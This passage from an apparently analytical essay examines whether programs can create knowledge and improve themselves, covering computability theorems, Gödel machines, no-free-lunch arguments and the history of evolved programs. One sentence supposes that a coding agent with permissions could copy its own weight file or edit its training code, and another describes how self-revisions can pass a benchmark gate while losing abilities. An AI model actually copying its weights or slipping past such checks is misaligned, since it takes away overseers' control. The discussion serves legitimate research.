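| AlphaZero's best moves | Not creative, by the same reasoning | Creative, without human games to draw on | As for AlphaGo |
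| A student who solves a new problem with methods a teacher taught | Presumably creative | Creative, even if the solution is new only to the student | Does not apply, though the teacher often couldn't explain how the student thought of it |
| A person whose brain natural selection produced | Creative | Creative, when the ideas are new, surprising and valuable | Does not apply, since there is no human designer |

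### Passing the credit back

Marks says in Mind Matters News that when a program writes a better program, the creativity comes from the programmer. People often talk this way. Discover once described an animated figure that "evolved the capacity for walking on its own", and said in the next sentence that the intelligence to do so came from clever programming.

But if whoever builds a learner gets the credit for what it produces, the same rule should apply to people. A student's proof would belong to the teacher. The teacher's ideas would belong to earlier teachers and eventually to natural selection, which built all their brains, so nobody would have created anything. If the credit goes to the learner instead, students get credit for their proofs and AlphaGo gets credit for move 37.

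People usually divide the credit, which seems sensible. In 2019 the language model GPT-2 produced some passable verse and a lot of junk. Budd and Scarfe say that if a person has to sift through a thousand outputs to find one good one, the person is the source of anything interesting. Nobody at DeepMind sifted through candidates for move 37. DeepMind's programmers deserve a lot of credit for the learning method, and thousands of Go players deserve some for the games AlphaGo was first trained on. That would still leave some credit for the program, but Marks has to say it deserves none.

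Perhaps his best reply is that credit belongs to whoever meant something by the work and understood it. Natural selection has no intentions, so it can't take the credit for human ideas. AlphaGo also has none, so the credit passes back along the chain until it reaches somebody who does, namely the programmers. Marks can add that programmers fix the range of possible answers and the rule for choosing among them, as he did with the dweebs, whereas a teacher does neither for a student. This reply has real force, and it lets Marks accept that evolution produced the human brain. (He may not want to. In ID the Future's *Can Evolutionary Processes Explain Human Creativity?* (2025), a podcast from the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, he and Holloway discuss the "information cost" of creativity. Denying that evolution explains human creativity would remove natural selection from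 the chain but leave the teachers in it.)

The point about range is convincing when the range is small, but much less so when it includes nearly everything. For example, a word processor can hold any possible novel, but we don't credit its developers with writing the novels people type in it.

The point about understanding has a different weakness. AlphaGo's programmers did not understand move 37 before the program played it, and a teacher may not understand a student's proof before reading it. If the programmers get the credit and the teacher doesn't, the reason must be that the student understands the work and AlphaGo does not. Marks therefore has to show first that machines cannot understand, and for that he relies on his claim that understanding is not computable. *Will AI Succeed?*, one side of a proposed debate book in which Bringsjord takes the other, points out that no argument of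 this kind has won general acceptance. The rule about credit doesn't independently support the claim that machines can't create, because it only works for someone who already accepts a very similar claim.

### Deutsch's walking robot

Deutsch also suspects that programmers supply the knowledge in evolved programs, but he proposed a way to check. The podcast episode *Deutsch's Theory of Knowledge* discusses the idea that the known universe has only two sources of knowledge, natural selection and human minds. On that view, when a computer search imitates natural selection, anything it seems to discover must have come from the people who set it up.

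Robots that evolve the ability to walk seem to be a counterexample. Researchers build a robot with legs and write a control program whose adjustable parts act as genes. An evolutionary algorithm starts with random genes and selects the versions that walk furthest. After enough generations, the robot walks.

Random genes don't remove the programmers' knowledge, because the programmers have already decided what each gene does. If a gene can lift, swing or lower one of a robot's six legs, there are 18 possible commands, and every one is a sensible part of walking. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch proposed replacing the programmers' knowledge with random numbers and seeing whether the robot still learns to walk. The search would then have to find useful commands as well as a useful order for them.

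If the robot walked, variation and selection would have created knowledge that no programmer had put in, and Deutsch says he would then concede that intelligence is an easier problem than he thought. That may concede too much, because walking is far from inventing explanations, and people would still have supplied the legs and the rule that distance counts as success. Marks could say that walking was always within the range of what the robot could do.

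If the robot never walked, the result would be harder to interpret. With a random encoding, almost every change might break the whole program, leaving selection with no slightly better version to keep. Natural selection had a whole planet and a very long time to arrive at the genetic code, so a failure after a month on a computer might only mean that a month was too short.

Even if selection convincingly failed without the programmers' 18 commands, that would show only that the programmers' knowledge was necessary. Testing whether it was sufficient would require keeping the commands and removing selection. There are $18^{12}$, or about $10^{15}$, possible sequences of 12 commands. If one sequence in a billion produces a walk, a thousand random tries have about a one in a million chance of finding one. In that case, the commands would almost certainly fail without selection too, and it would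 be wrong to say that the gait had been in them from the start.

### Why credit doesn't settle the matter

If Marks is right that programmers deserve the credit for everything their program discovers, then AlphaZero's programmers deserve it for every game the program played against itself, from the first to the last. But they did their work before the first game, and the program improved through millions of games without another idea from them. An intelligence explosion depends on whether people have to do more work before each new improvement, and deciding who deserves the credit doesn't settle that.

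Deutsch's suspicion matters more here than Marks's rule because it leads to a prediction. If a search can only bring out knowledge people put into it, it should improve for a while and then stop, as the self-optimizing compiler does, until somebody adds more. If it keeps improving long after the last human contribution, either it is finding new knowledge or people put in far more than they knew. Which of these is true would make little difference to the speed of AI progress.

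## Whether any theorem forbids a program from writing a better one

Deutsch only suspects that a search runs out of the knowledge people put into it, but other critics think mathematics has settled the matter. In the 2020 Mind Matters article, the programmer Jonathan Bartlett compares a search that works well on every problem to a perpetual motion machine. He considers the case against such a search more solid than the case against the machine, because it is purely mathematical. He relies on the no free lunch theorems, and Holloway adds the halting problem and Kolmogorov complexity. These results are sound, but they rule out less than Bartlett and Holloway suppose, and they mostly apply to human programmers as well.

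### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, somebody could write a second program that ran the first on the second program's own code and then did the opposite of whatever the first predicted.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every question about what a program computes, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof, illustrated here with sorting. Suppose a checker could decide whether any program sorts lists correctly. To find out whether a machine $M$ stops on an input $w$, we could write a new program that first runs $M$ on $w$ and, if that finishes, sorts the list it was given. The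 new program sorts correctly if and only if $M$ stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply this reasoning to a program that revises itself. Let $p$ be the current program, $q$ a proposed replacement, and $V$ a gate that always finishes and either accepts $q$ or rejects it. To keep things simple, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise scores 0. Suppose $p$ scores 0. Now let $q$ be a program that runs the gate on itself and does this:

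$$q(0) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } V \text{ accepts } q \\ 1 & \text{if } V \text{ rejects } q \end{cases}$$

If the gate accepts $q$, it has accepted a program no better than $p$, and if it rejects $q$, it has rejected a real improvement. A theorem of Stephen Kleene's guarantees that a program can obtain its own code in this way. It is also impossible to build a gate that uses random numbers and errs at most a third of the time, or a procedure that finds at least one improvement in every list of proposals that contains one.

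These theorems rule out a single procedure that always finishes and is right about every program. They don't prevent anyone from showing that a particular rewrite is better. For example, a program that sorts a million numbers by comparing every pair makes about 500 billion comparisons, while one that repeatedly merges sorted halves needs about 20 million. Programmers can prove that both sort correctly and that the second makes fewer comparisons.

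The theorems also don't apply to tests with a time limit. If the gate runs each candidate for at most $T$ steps, a candidate that runs the gate inside itself will need more than $T$ steps, so it runs out of time before it can do the opposite of the gate's verdict. With a limited number of candidates, the gate can test them all and pick one that scores higher.

The drawback is that the test may miss lost abilities. Moser and colleagues construct a program that solves every task in a benchmark, but too slowly to score. If the benchmark has ten tasks, the program starts with a score of 0. Each revision makes it fast enough to score on one task but unable to solve another. After five revisions, all of which pass the test, it scores 5 but solves only five tasks instead of ten. Occasionally running the benchmark with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

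Their theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a procedure guaranteed to return an answer. But people can't settle every case either. For example, nobody knows whether a program searching for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes would ever find one and stop. Programmers release new versions of software after some testing and review, and some are worse than the old ones. Programmers still produce better programs, even though they have no general method for recognizing them.

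*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes a related theorem which says that, under its modelling assumptions, finite internal self-modification keeps a system in the same computational class. A program that rewrites itself is still a program, so it can never solve the halting problem. But it may get much faster at problems that programs can solve, and designing AI seems to be one of those unless Penrose is right that human thought isn't computable.

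### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that changes itself only when it has proved that the change will help. It starts with an ordinary program for doing its task and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has a list of axioms, which describe its hardware, its own initial code, whatever is known about its environment, and a utility function, the formula that defines success. It then works as follows:

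1. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites together with possible proofs about them.
2. It looks for a proof of one specific statement, that making the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone.
3. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

The proof must show that the rewrite beats waiting for a better one, because a machine that leaves its code alone continues to search. Each accepted change is therefore optimal, relative to the axioms and the initial search. The machine doesn't always need to calculate exact utilities. For example, it might prove fairly easily that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the time it takes to install the new version. It can also change its utility function, but only if the change is better according to the old one.

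Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits this design. Any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore improvements whose benefit it cannot prove. Moser and colleagues show that any system that requires such proofs misses infinitely many real improvements. Schmidhuber replies that people cannot do much without a proof either. This seems wrong, because people often adopt a change after it works in tests. A program can do that too, so the limit comes from requiring proof.

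The practical difficulty is finding useful proofs in a reasonable time. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) reported that nobody had implemented a Gödel machine, and described it as intractable to prove both that a rewrite is beneficial and that adopting it is better than continuing to search. It is also hard to write axioms that describe the real world accurately enough to prove anything interesting. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), practical systems inspired by the Gödel machine have replaced proof with statistical estimates or tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, tests rewrites on coding benchmarks.

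### Kolmogorov complexity and searching every program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols, $K$, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very low complexity, because a short program can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because the shortest way to print them is to list them. If a program $p$ turns an input $x$ into an output $y$, then

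$$K(y) \le K(p) + K(x) + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The reason is that $p$ and $x$ together are already a recipe for $y$.

So a program cannot write another program that contains more algorithmic information than it started with, apart from the constant. Holloway thinks limits like this rule out a search for novelty. He told Mind Matters that he and Marks had proved that an algorithm cannot generate endless novelty. The title of their paper, *Observation of Unbounded Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms is Unknowable*, makes a weaker claim, since endless novelty could occur without anyone being able to confirm it.

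The bound looks severe for a program that improves itself without outside input. After $n$ rounds, its latest version depends only on the original program and the number $n$. Writing down a number as large as a billion takes about 30 bits, so a billion rounds of self-improvement could add only a few dozen bits of algorithmic information, plus the constant.

But AlphaZero shows that this may matter little. A fairly short program produced its trained network from the rules of a game and random numbers, which a short program could have generated from a single starting number. So the trained network need not contain much more algorithmic information than it did before training, when it was random.

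Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a program and ignores how long it takes to run. The product of two secret 300-digit primes determines both primes, and a program of a few lines would eventually find them. But nobody could wait that long, so being told the primes would be very useful. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a measure of information for observers with limited time. By this measure, a fixed rule can create information. For example, a simple rule for repeatedly recolouring a row of black and white cells can produce patterns with structure that such an observer can learn.

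A program can also find a faster program that its author did not know. The simplest way is to try every program in order of length and test each one. The trouble is that some programs never stop, and the searcher can't always tell which. Leonid Levin found a way around this in the 1970s, for problems whose solutions are quick to check. His method runs all programs side by side and gives a program of $l$ bits a fraction $2^{-l}$ of the computing time. Bad programs can run forever without blocking the others. As Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, explains, if some program of $l$ bits solves the problem, and running it and checking its answer takes time $t$, Levin's search finishes within about

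$$2^l \cdot t.$$

Suppose $t$ is one second. If the program is 20 bits long, the search takes at most 12 days. At 40 bits, it could take 35,000 years. At 100 bits, or about a dozen characters of text, it could take about three trillion times the age of the universe.

Hutter's algorithm avoids multiplying the running time by this factor. It starts with a correct but possibly slow program, such as the ordinary method of multiplying two square tables of numbers, which takes about $2n^3$ operations for tables with $n$ rows. It spends 10% of its time searching all possible proofs for programs that provably do the same job within some time bound, another 10% working out those bounds, and 80% running whichever program currently has the best bound. A known method takes about $n^{2.81}$ operations, but when Hutter wrote, nobody knew whether one taking about $n^2 \log n$ existed. If one exists and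 has a suitable proof, Hutter's algorithm will find it and, for large enough tables, take at most about five times as long as that method.

Hutter did not need to know the faster method or how to prove that it works, so his algorithm is a counterexample to the idea that a program can only find what its author put into it. However, the algorithm also has to spend a fixed amount of time finding the proof, and that time doubles with each extra bit of the proof's length. For a proof 1,000 bits long, the guarantee allows for more than $10^{300}$ steps.

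A defender of the creativity argument could reasonably say that creativity lets people avoid this kind of search. The question then becomes one of speed. A program would need to propose good candidates often enough to make the search practical, but no theorem about Kolmogorov complexity shows that only people can do that. If the brain is computable, the same bound applies to people. They get new information by observing the world, and a program can also do so by running experiments.

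Outside information does seem to matter when a model learns from its own output. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes a result by Hector Zenil that such training degenerates if the share of outside information falls towards zero. According to the survey, nobody has established how much is enough. The information need not come from a person, since a program's test results also count. Scientists who stopped doing experiments and read only one another's papers would probably have a similar problem.

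### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready published their no free lunch theorems for search in 1997. Consider a finite set of candidates and every possible way of giving each one a score from a finite list. Suppose two search methods, $a_1$ and $a_2$, never try the same candidate twice. After $m$ tries, each method has seen some sequence of scores, $d$. Then, for every such sequence,

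$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2),$$

where the sums run over every possible scoring function $f$. So if all functions are equally likely, no method does better than any other, or better than random guessing.

Suppose there are three candidates and each scores either 0 or 1, which allows eight scoring functions. If a search tries the first candidate and it scores 1, four functions are still possible. Each untried candidate scores 1 in two of them and 0 in the other two, so the first score gives no information about which candidate to try next. The same is true for any number of candidates and scores.

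Marks and the mathematician and philosopher William Dembski, a prominent advocate of intelligent design, developed this into a way of measuring how much help a search gets. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, argue that a search does no better than random guessing on average unless it exploits information about the particular problem. Let $p$ be the probability that a blind search succeeds, and let $q$ be the probability that an assisted search succeeds with the same number of tries. The assisted search's active information is

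$$I_+ = \log_2 \frac{q}{p}.$$

For example, suppose the target is a 20-bit password, which has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible values. If the only feedback is whether a guess is right, 21 different guesses have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of including the password.

Now suppose that each guess also brings a count of how many bits are correct. Start by guessing 20 zeros. Then change the first bit to a 1 and guess again. If the count goes up, the first bit is a 1, and if it goes down, the first bit is a 0. After doing this separately for 19 of the bits, the original count reveals the last one, so the 21st guess is certain to be right. The active information is

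$$\log_2 \frac{1}{21/2^{20}} \approx 15.6 \text{ bits}.$$

In this example, the help came from somebody who knew the password and wrote a program that leaked it a little at a time. In *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and Marks (2010) ask where a successful search gets its help, and suggest that the difficulty has only moved up a level, to finding a good search method. In a simple version of this argument, someone picks a method at random from a set with an average success rate of $p$. If a fraction $r$ of the methods succeed with probability at least $q$, the average must be at least $rq$, so $r$ is at most $p/q$. The chance of picking one of these good methods is therefore at most $p/q$, and the searcher has gained nothing.

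The arithmetic is right, but there are two weaknesses in using it against self-improving programs.

Schmidhuber points out that the no free lunch theorems concern a special case, in which performance is averaged over problems drawn uniformly from a finite set. Almost every function in such a set is noise. Most ways of assigning yes or no to each of the roughly one million 20-bit strings have no description much shorter than a million bits, but people can state the problems they want to solve in a few pages. Felsenstein and English (2015) discuss the corresponding question in biology in *Fitness surfaces and searches*. If fitness were assigned to genomes at random, changing one letter of DNA would be as drastic as replacing every letter. Real organisms usually survive a small change, so the fitness of one genome is evidence about the fitness of similar genomes. Similarly, changing one line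 of a program often leaves most of its behaviour intact.

The second weakness is that assistance need not come from somebody who knows the answer. Some password checkers compare a guess with the password one symbol at a time and stop at the first mistake. An attacker who times the comparison accurately enough can tell where that mistake is. For a 20-bit password, the attacker can correct the wrong bit after each guess and find the password within 21 guesses. The active information is again 15.6 bits, even though the programmer was trying to reveal nothing.

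A program that searches for faster programs gets its feedback in the same way. People decide to time the candidates, but they don't know which is fastest until the processor runs them. Dembski's account seems to allow for this. In ID The Future's *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026), he still defends conservation of information as a law under which a search redistributes information from existing sources. If those sources can include a processor or the rules of Go, the law doesn't require a person to contribute before each improvement.

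The theorem applies to people too, because its proof works for any rule for choosing the next candidate, even one that no computer could follow. It therefore rules out a universally good search even on something other than a computer, where Bartlett says such a search would have to run. Human programmers succeed because their problems have structure and they know something about it. Hall discusses a similar argument that a system must favour some conclusions over others to learn quickly, which makes it less general. That is presumably true of people, who find it much easier to learn a language as children than to picture four-dimensional objects.

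### Von Neumann's complexity threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann was puzzled that machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things have evolved into more complex ones. In work he began in the late 1940s, he proposed that machines below a critical level of complexity make things less complex than themselves, but machines above it can make more complex ones. He thought the process above that level could become "explosive". His proposal resembles Turing's comparison between ideas and an atomic pile, and it is an argument that self-improvement is possible.

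Von Neumann showed that a machine could at least avoid the decline by making a full copy of itself. His design has a constructor that can build any machine from a blueprint, a copier that duplicates blueprints, and a controller. The controller first has the copier duplicate the blueprint of the whole machine. The constructor then builds a second machine from the blueprint, and the controller attaches the copied blueprint to it. The copier doesn't need to interpret the blueprint, and the blueprint doesn't need to contain a blueprint of itself, so the design avoids an infinite regress.

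The machine and its blueprint can also include an additional part. If a random error in the blueprint damages the constructor, copier or controller, the offspring probably can't reproduce. But if the error changes only the added part, the offspring will pass on the change, and natural selection can preserve it if it is useful. A machine can therefore have descendants more complex than itself without anybody designing them.

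This shows that such growth is possible, but not where the threshold lies or how fast growth would be above it. Von Neumann defined complexity only loosely, as the "potentiality to do things". Hall notes that chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, which suggests that some threshold exists for minds. He also thinks the average person may fall just below the level needed for unlimited self-improvement.

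Zhang and colleagues argue that a similar threshold applies to language models, and that the critical ability is introspection, which they define as a system's ability to simulate its own operation well enough to find and correct its faults. They use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that simulates its own code for up to $T$ steps, evaluates the result, and outputs a modified version of itself. They conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this sort of structure.

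The paper proves that a program with the required structure can reach every possible program through a finite series of modifications. However, many of those programs are useless, and one of the procedures in the proof steps through possible contents in order of length. This is much like exhaustive search, and the exponential time it takes would make it hopeless as a way of finding improvements. The paper states that having the required structure does not guarantee better performance.

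It also concludes that current language models have not been shown to cross the threshold. A model typically cannot read or change its own weights, which are far too numerous to fit in the text it can process at once. Its reports about itself may only repeat patterns in its training data. The paper reviews experiments with conflicting results. Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict the first model's behaviour, but Siyuan Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they tested models' knowledge of their own grammatical judgements.

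Even if the conjecture is true, a model may not need to understand its own weights. Von Neumann's copier duplicates a blueprint without interpreting it, and a coding agent with the right permissions could copy a file of weights the same way. The agent could also edit the much shorter program that trains the weights. If the system that improves is a whole AI laboratory, its computers already store a complete description of the model.

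People don't meet the standard. No programmer has a blueprint of their own brain or can simulate it in detail, yet programmers wrote AlphaGo, which plays Go much better than they do. This doesn't refute the conjecture, which concerns systems that modify themselves. But it shows that people can write a program that is better than they are at a difficult task without such self-knowledge, and an AI system could design its successor in the same way.

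## What evolved and self-modifying programs achieved before language models

Between the mid-1970s and about 2021, researchers built programs that searched for mathematical concepts, electrical circuits, digital creatures and learning methods. A few of the results beat the best human work. Most of these programs could not improve how they searched. EURISKO's author designed it to do so, but it only partly succeeded.

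### AM and EURISKO

In 1976 Douglas Lenat finished AM, a program that looked for interesting mathematical concepts, as his doctoral project at Stanford. He gave it about a hundred sketchy concepts from elementary set theory and 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. A heuristic might propose looking for a more general version of a concept that had proved useful. Each proposal went onto a list with the reasons for trying it, and AM worked on whichever had the highest priority. Lenat reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts in one hour, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. It also conjectured unique factorization, the theorem that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, though it could not prove this or anything else.

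AM stored concepts as short programs in the language Lisp and made new concepts by making small edits to these programs. For example, a Lisp program can test whether two lists are equal by comparing their first items and then applying the same test to the rest of each list. If an edit deletes the comparison of first items, the program tests only whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of a number.

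Small edits to programs are seldom as useful as AM's were. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat attributed AM's success to a deep relationship between Lisp and mathematics. John McCarthy had built ties to the foundations of mathematics into Lisp, so a small change to one useful definition often produced another useful one. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), gave representation a "crucial and unique role" in forming theories. Much of what AM found was only a few small edits from its starting point, so McCarthy deserves some of the credit.

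AM made less progress once it reached fields too far from set theory, because its old heuristics no longer suited them and it could not make good new ones. Lenat tried to fix this by having the program explore heuristics as it did other subjects. But when he applied the same kinds of edit to heuristics written in Lisp, the resulting rules were nearly always useless or worse. So he designed a new language, used in EURISKO, that split each heuristic into dozens of separate entries for its conditions, actions and other properties. Changing one entry usually produced a meaningful rule.

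Lenat tried EURISKO in eight areas, including number theory, chip design and discovering heuristics that help to discover heuristics. Its best-known result was a fleet of warships for the 1981 national tournament of the game Traveller, where each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend. Most players bought fancy weapons. After some 10,000 simulated battles, EURISKO had a fleet of many cheap, lightly armoured, barely moving ships, which won easily.

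In the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, the journalist George Johnson quotes Lenat as dividing the credit "about 60/40% Lenat/Eurisko". Lenat said that the program came up with all the innovative designs, while he noticed errors in its design rules that would otherwise have wasted an enormous amount of time. In a history of EURISKO on the Alignment Forum, Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg write that Lenat left it running each night and checked it in the morning, sometimes deleting unpromising heuristics or adding others. A contributor to *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suspects that even 40% is too much credit for EURISKO. Running the program with and without Lenat's morning visits would have tested this, but there is no record that anyone did. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich similarly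 called AM a methodological failure, because nobody had followed it up with experiments on why it succeeded and failed.

Lenat stored EURISKO's control loop, which picks a topic, picks a task and applies a heuristic, in the same form as everything else in the program so that EURISKO could rewrite it. He mentions in passing that this "has always resulted in bugs". EURISKO could therefore add useful rules to its library but could not improve the procedure that used them. Even the rules depended on a language that Lenat had spent years getting right. Haase (1987) observed in *Discovery Systems* that, after the excitement over AM, no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed.

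### Koza's evolved inventions

Genetic programming grew rapidly in the 1990s, largely through the work of John Koza at Stanford. His *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (2010) lists 76 results that he considers competitive with human work, up from 36 in the earlier *Routine Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Programming*. A result qualifies if it meets any of eight criteria, such as matching a previously patented invention or competing well against people or human-written programs in a contest. Some criteria are easier to meet than they sound. For example, matching an invention patented in 1917 counts.

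That patent is George Campbell's and covers a filter that lets low-frequency signals through and blocks high ones. To evolve such a filter, Koza's group supplied a list of electrical components, some standard ways of connecting them, a circuit simulator and an evaluator that compared each circuit's behaviour with the specification. The best circuit in the first random generation had one working part, a capacitor that drained off a little of the unwanted signal. The best at the end of the run matched Campbell's design, which nobody had put into the program, with seven identical sections in a row, each containing a capacitor and an inductor.

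The search usually found a design that differed from the patented one. For six patented circuits and six patented lenses, only one evolved circuit and one evolved lens infringed the patent. The others either used the same scientific principle in a different structure or solved the problem in a new way. Jason Lohn and colleagues evolved an antenna shaped like a bent paperclip for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, and it flew in 2006. Their search added straight pieces of wire one at a time, choosing the length and angle of each.

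Koza argues that people needed little insight to set up these searches. His group described lenses in the ordinary format that optical designers use, without adding the laws of optics or any rules of thumb about good lenses. This is a fair reply to the suspicion that programmers build the answer into the set-up. But the simulators, which used most of the computing time, did contain the laws of optics and electronics. Koza's group worked in fields where physicists had already made it possible to score any candidate automatically.

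The group's results also improved as its computers got faster. Between 1987 and 2002 it used five computer systems, the last 13,900 times as fast as the first. It got no human-competitive results on the first system and twelve on the last. Very long runs on the last system, 28.8 days instead of the usual three or so, then produced two new inventions that earned a patent. By Koza's account, each tenfold increase in computing power raised the quality of the results by roughly one step, from toy problems to old patents, then recent patents, then new inventions. The chip industry supplied the extra computing power, so the search made steady progress without speeding itself up.

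Koza expected this trend to continue. If chips kept doubling in capacity every 18 months, an 80-hour run would take about 48 minutes after a decade and less than a minute after two. He therefore predicted that people would increasingly use genetic programming to generate "ever-more complex human-competitive results". Mind Matters' *Can Computers Evolve to Program Themselves Without Programmers?* credits him with a bolder forecast, that programming by evolution would be prevalent within about fifty years. That attribution appears to be mistaken. Sipper's *Darwinian Software Engineering* traces the forecast to a 2010 paper he wrote with Michael Orlov, so the fifty years would end around 2060. Orlov and Sipper's own system, FINCH, needed an existing program to start from. In one example in their *Flight of the Finch through the Java Wilderness*, it started with a jumble of logarithms and sines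 and evolved a program that computes $x^4+x^3+x^2+x$.

Koza's milder forecast has held up moderately well. Researchers have competed for an annual prize for human-competitive results since 2004, and they still have results to enter. But the growing complexity did not extend to ordinary software. In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, Yampolskiy (2018) found no case of anyone evolving a non-trivial program from scratch.

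### Tierra and Avida

Koza's searches stopped when they met a specification, but the ecologist Thomas Ray wanted evolution without one. *An Evolutionary Approach to Synthetic Biology* proposes starting natural selection inside a computer and letting it produce whatever forms suit that environment. In 1990 Ray wrote Tierra, in which programs had no task except to copy themselves. He wrote a single ancestor, 80 instructions long, and released it into a block of memory where bits occasionally flipped. When the memory filled up, Tierra deleted mostly the oldest programs and those that had made errors.

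Parasites soon appeared. They were only 45 instructions long because they had lost the code for copying and ran a neighbour's instead. Hosts evolved that resisted them, followed by programs that exploited the parasites. One program could copy itself without help in 22 instructions. Another evolved a faster copying loop that moved several instructions on each pass, a technique human programmers also use. Ray had planned none of these. But the programs were mostly getting better at copying themselves, which the ancestor could already do, and Ray's later version, which ran across a network of computers, did not produce the great increase in complexity he had hoped for.

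Avida, which Charles Ofria, Christoph Adami and Titus Brown began in 1993, added rewards for programs that did something besides copying themselves. In 2003, Richard Lenski, Ofria, Robert Pennock and Adami used it for probably the best experiment in the field, which tested whether evolution could produce a function called EQU. EQU compares two strings of bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The only logical operation in Avida's instruction set was NAND, which outputs a 0 if both inputs are 1 and a 1 otherwise. Building EQU takes at least five NANDs, plus instructions to move the intermediate results around.

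The ancestral program could copy itself but could not perform any logic functions. The experimenters rewarded nine logic functions with extra processor time, which let an organism reproduce faster. The simplest functions doubled an organism's processing speed, and the most complex, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, using different code in different populations. The first organisms to perform it differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but from the original ancestor by many. Some of the mutations along the way were harmful when they occurred.

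When the experimenters then rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50 populations, so the rewards for simpler functions were evidently essential. In 2009 Marks, Dembski and Winston Ewert argued that these rewards were information supplied by Avida's programmers. People did supply the rewards, but they specified only which functions would earn one, not how to compute any of them, so the programs that evolved to compute EQU were new.

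An organism that could perform all nine functions also had nothing left to gain except speed. Researchers added more functions, but then the novelty depended on people adding them. In 1998, Mark Bedau, Emile Snyder and Norman Packard had tried to measure how fast evolving systems produce new adaptations that last. They found growth without an apparent limit in the fossil record, but not in the two artificial systems they compared it with, one of which was similar to Tierra.

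### Textbook programming problems

Researchers in genetic programming long chose their own test problems, which made it hard to tell whether the field was advancing. In 2015 Thomas Helmuth and Lee Spector published a common set of 29 problems like those in beginner programming courses, and Helmuth and Peter Kelly added 25 more in 2021. One problem, which can be solved in six lines of Python, is to add up the character codes in a piece of text, take the remainder after dividing by 64, and print the matching character as a checksum.

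*Choose Your Programming Copilot* (Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf, 2021) collected the published results. Of the first 29 problems, the two most successful styles of genetic programming had solved 25 each, or 26 between them. Of the newer 25, genetic programming had solved 17. The field's best work on general programming in 2021 was therefore solving most of the exercises in a beginners' course. Even these totals are generous, because a problem counts as solved if a single run in any paper succeeded, and researchers usually do 100 runs.

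The same paper tested GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on a language model, on these problems, with ten suggestions allowed for each. Copilot solved 24 of the 29 and 15 of the 25. The two methods often solved different problems. In the newer set, Copilot solved four that genetic programming had not, but failed on six that genetic programming had solved.

*GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025) questions whether this was a fair contest. Copilot received a written description of each task, and its model had trained on 159 GB of code from 54 million public repositories. Those repositories almost certainly included solutions to one of the problems, Fizz Buzz, which is a stock interview question. Genetic programming worked from examples of inputs and outputs, with far less computing. A near tie under those conditions reflects well on genetic programming as a search method, but it was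 already behind as a tool for programmers. Sobania and colleagues point out that it took too long, usually needed a huge number of hand-labelled examples, and produced bloated code that people struggled to read.

### AutoML-Zero

In 2020 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google tried to evolve machine learning algorithms. Holloway accused their program, AutoML-Zero, of finding quick hacks. According to the paper, its first candidates were empty, though press accounts described them as random combinations of mathematical operations.

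Each candidate had three parts. The first set up the memory, the second made a prediction about an example, and the third updated the memory using the right answer. Mutations inserted or deleted an instruction, changed what an instruction acted on, or replaced a whole part with random code. The evaluator ran each candidate on small image tasks and measured its accuracy on examples not used in training.

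The search first found simple linear models, then gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in whichever direction reduces the error, and then two-layer neural networks. Later candidates added techniques people already used, such as adding noise to the inputs and averaging the weights during training. The best candidate scored about 84% at telling apart pairs of image categories, compared with about 82% for a human-designed two-layer network. The researchers estimated that working methods can be as rare as one in $10^{12}$ candidates even for a trivial task, so blind luck is not a plausible explanation.

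"Zero" is an overstatement, though. The designers had fixed:

- the division into three parts, and the loop that shows the program one example at a time and then reveals the answer
- a memory that holds numbers, vectors and matrices
- a list of about 65 operations, including matrix multiplication, which is most of what a neural network does
- the tasks and the measure of accuracy
- the evolutionary search

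AutoML-Zero deliberately excluded any operation that calculates gradients, so rediscovering gradient descent is a real achievement. But the two-layer networks it evolved were a decades-old idea. Each part of a program was a sequence of instructions without loops, so a hundred-layer network would have needed separate instructions for every layer. The evolved programs could learn, but none of them took over any of the search, which relied on the same random mutations from start to finish.

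### Repairing and speeding up existing software

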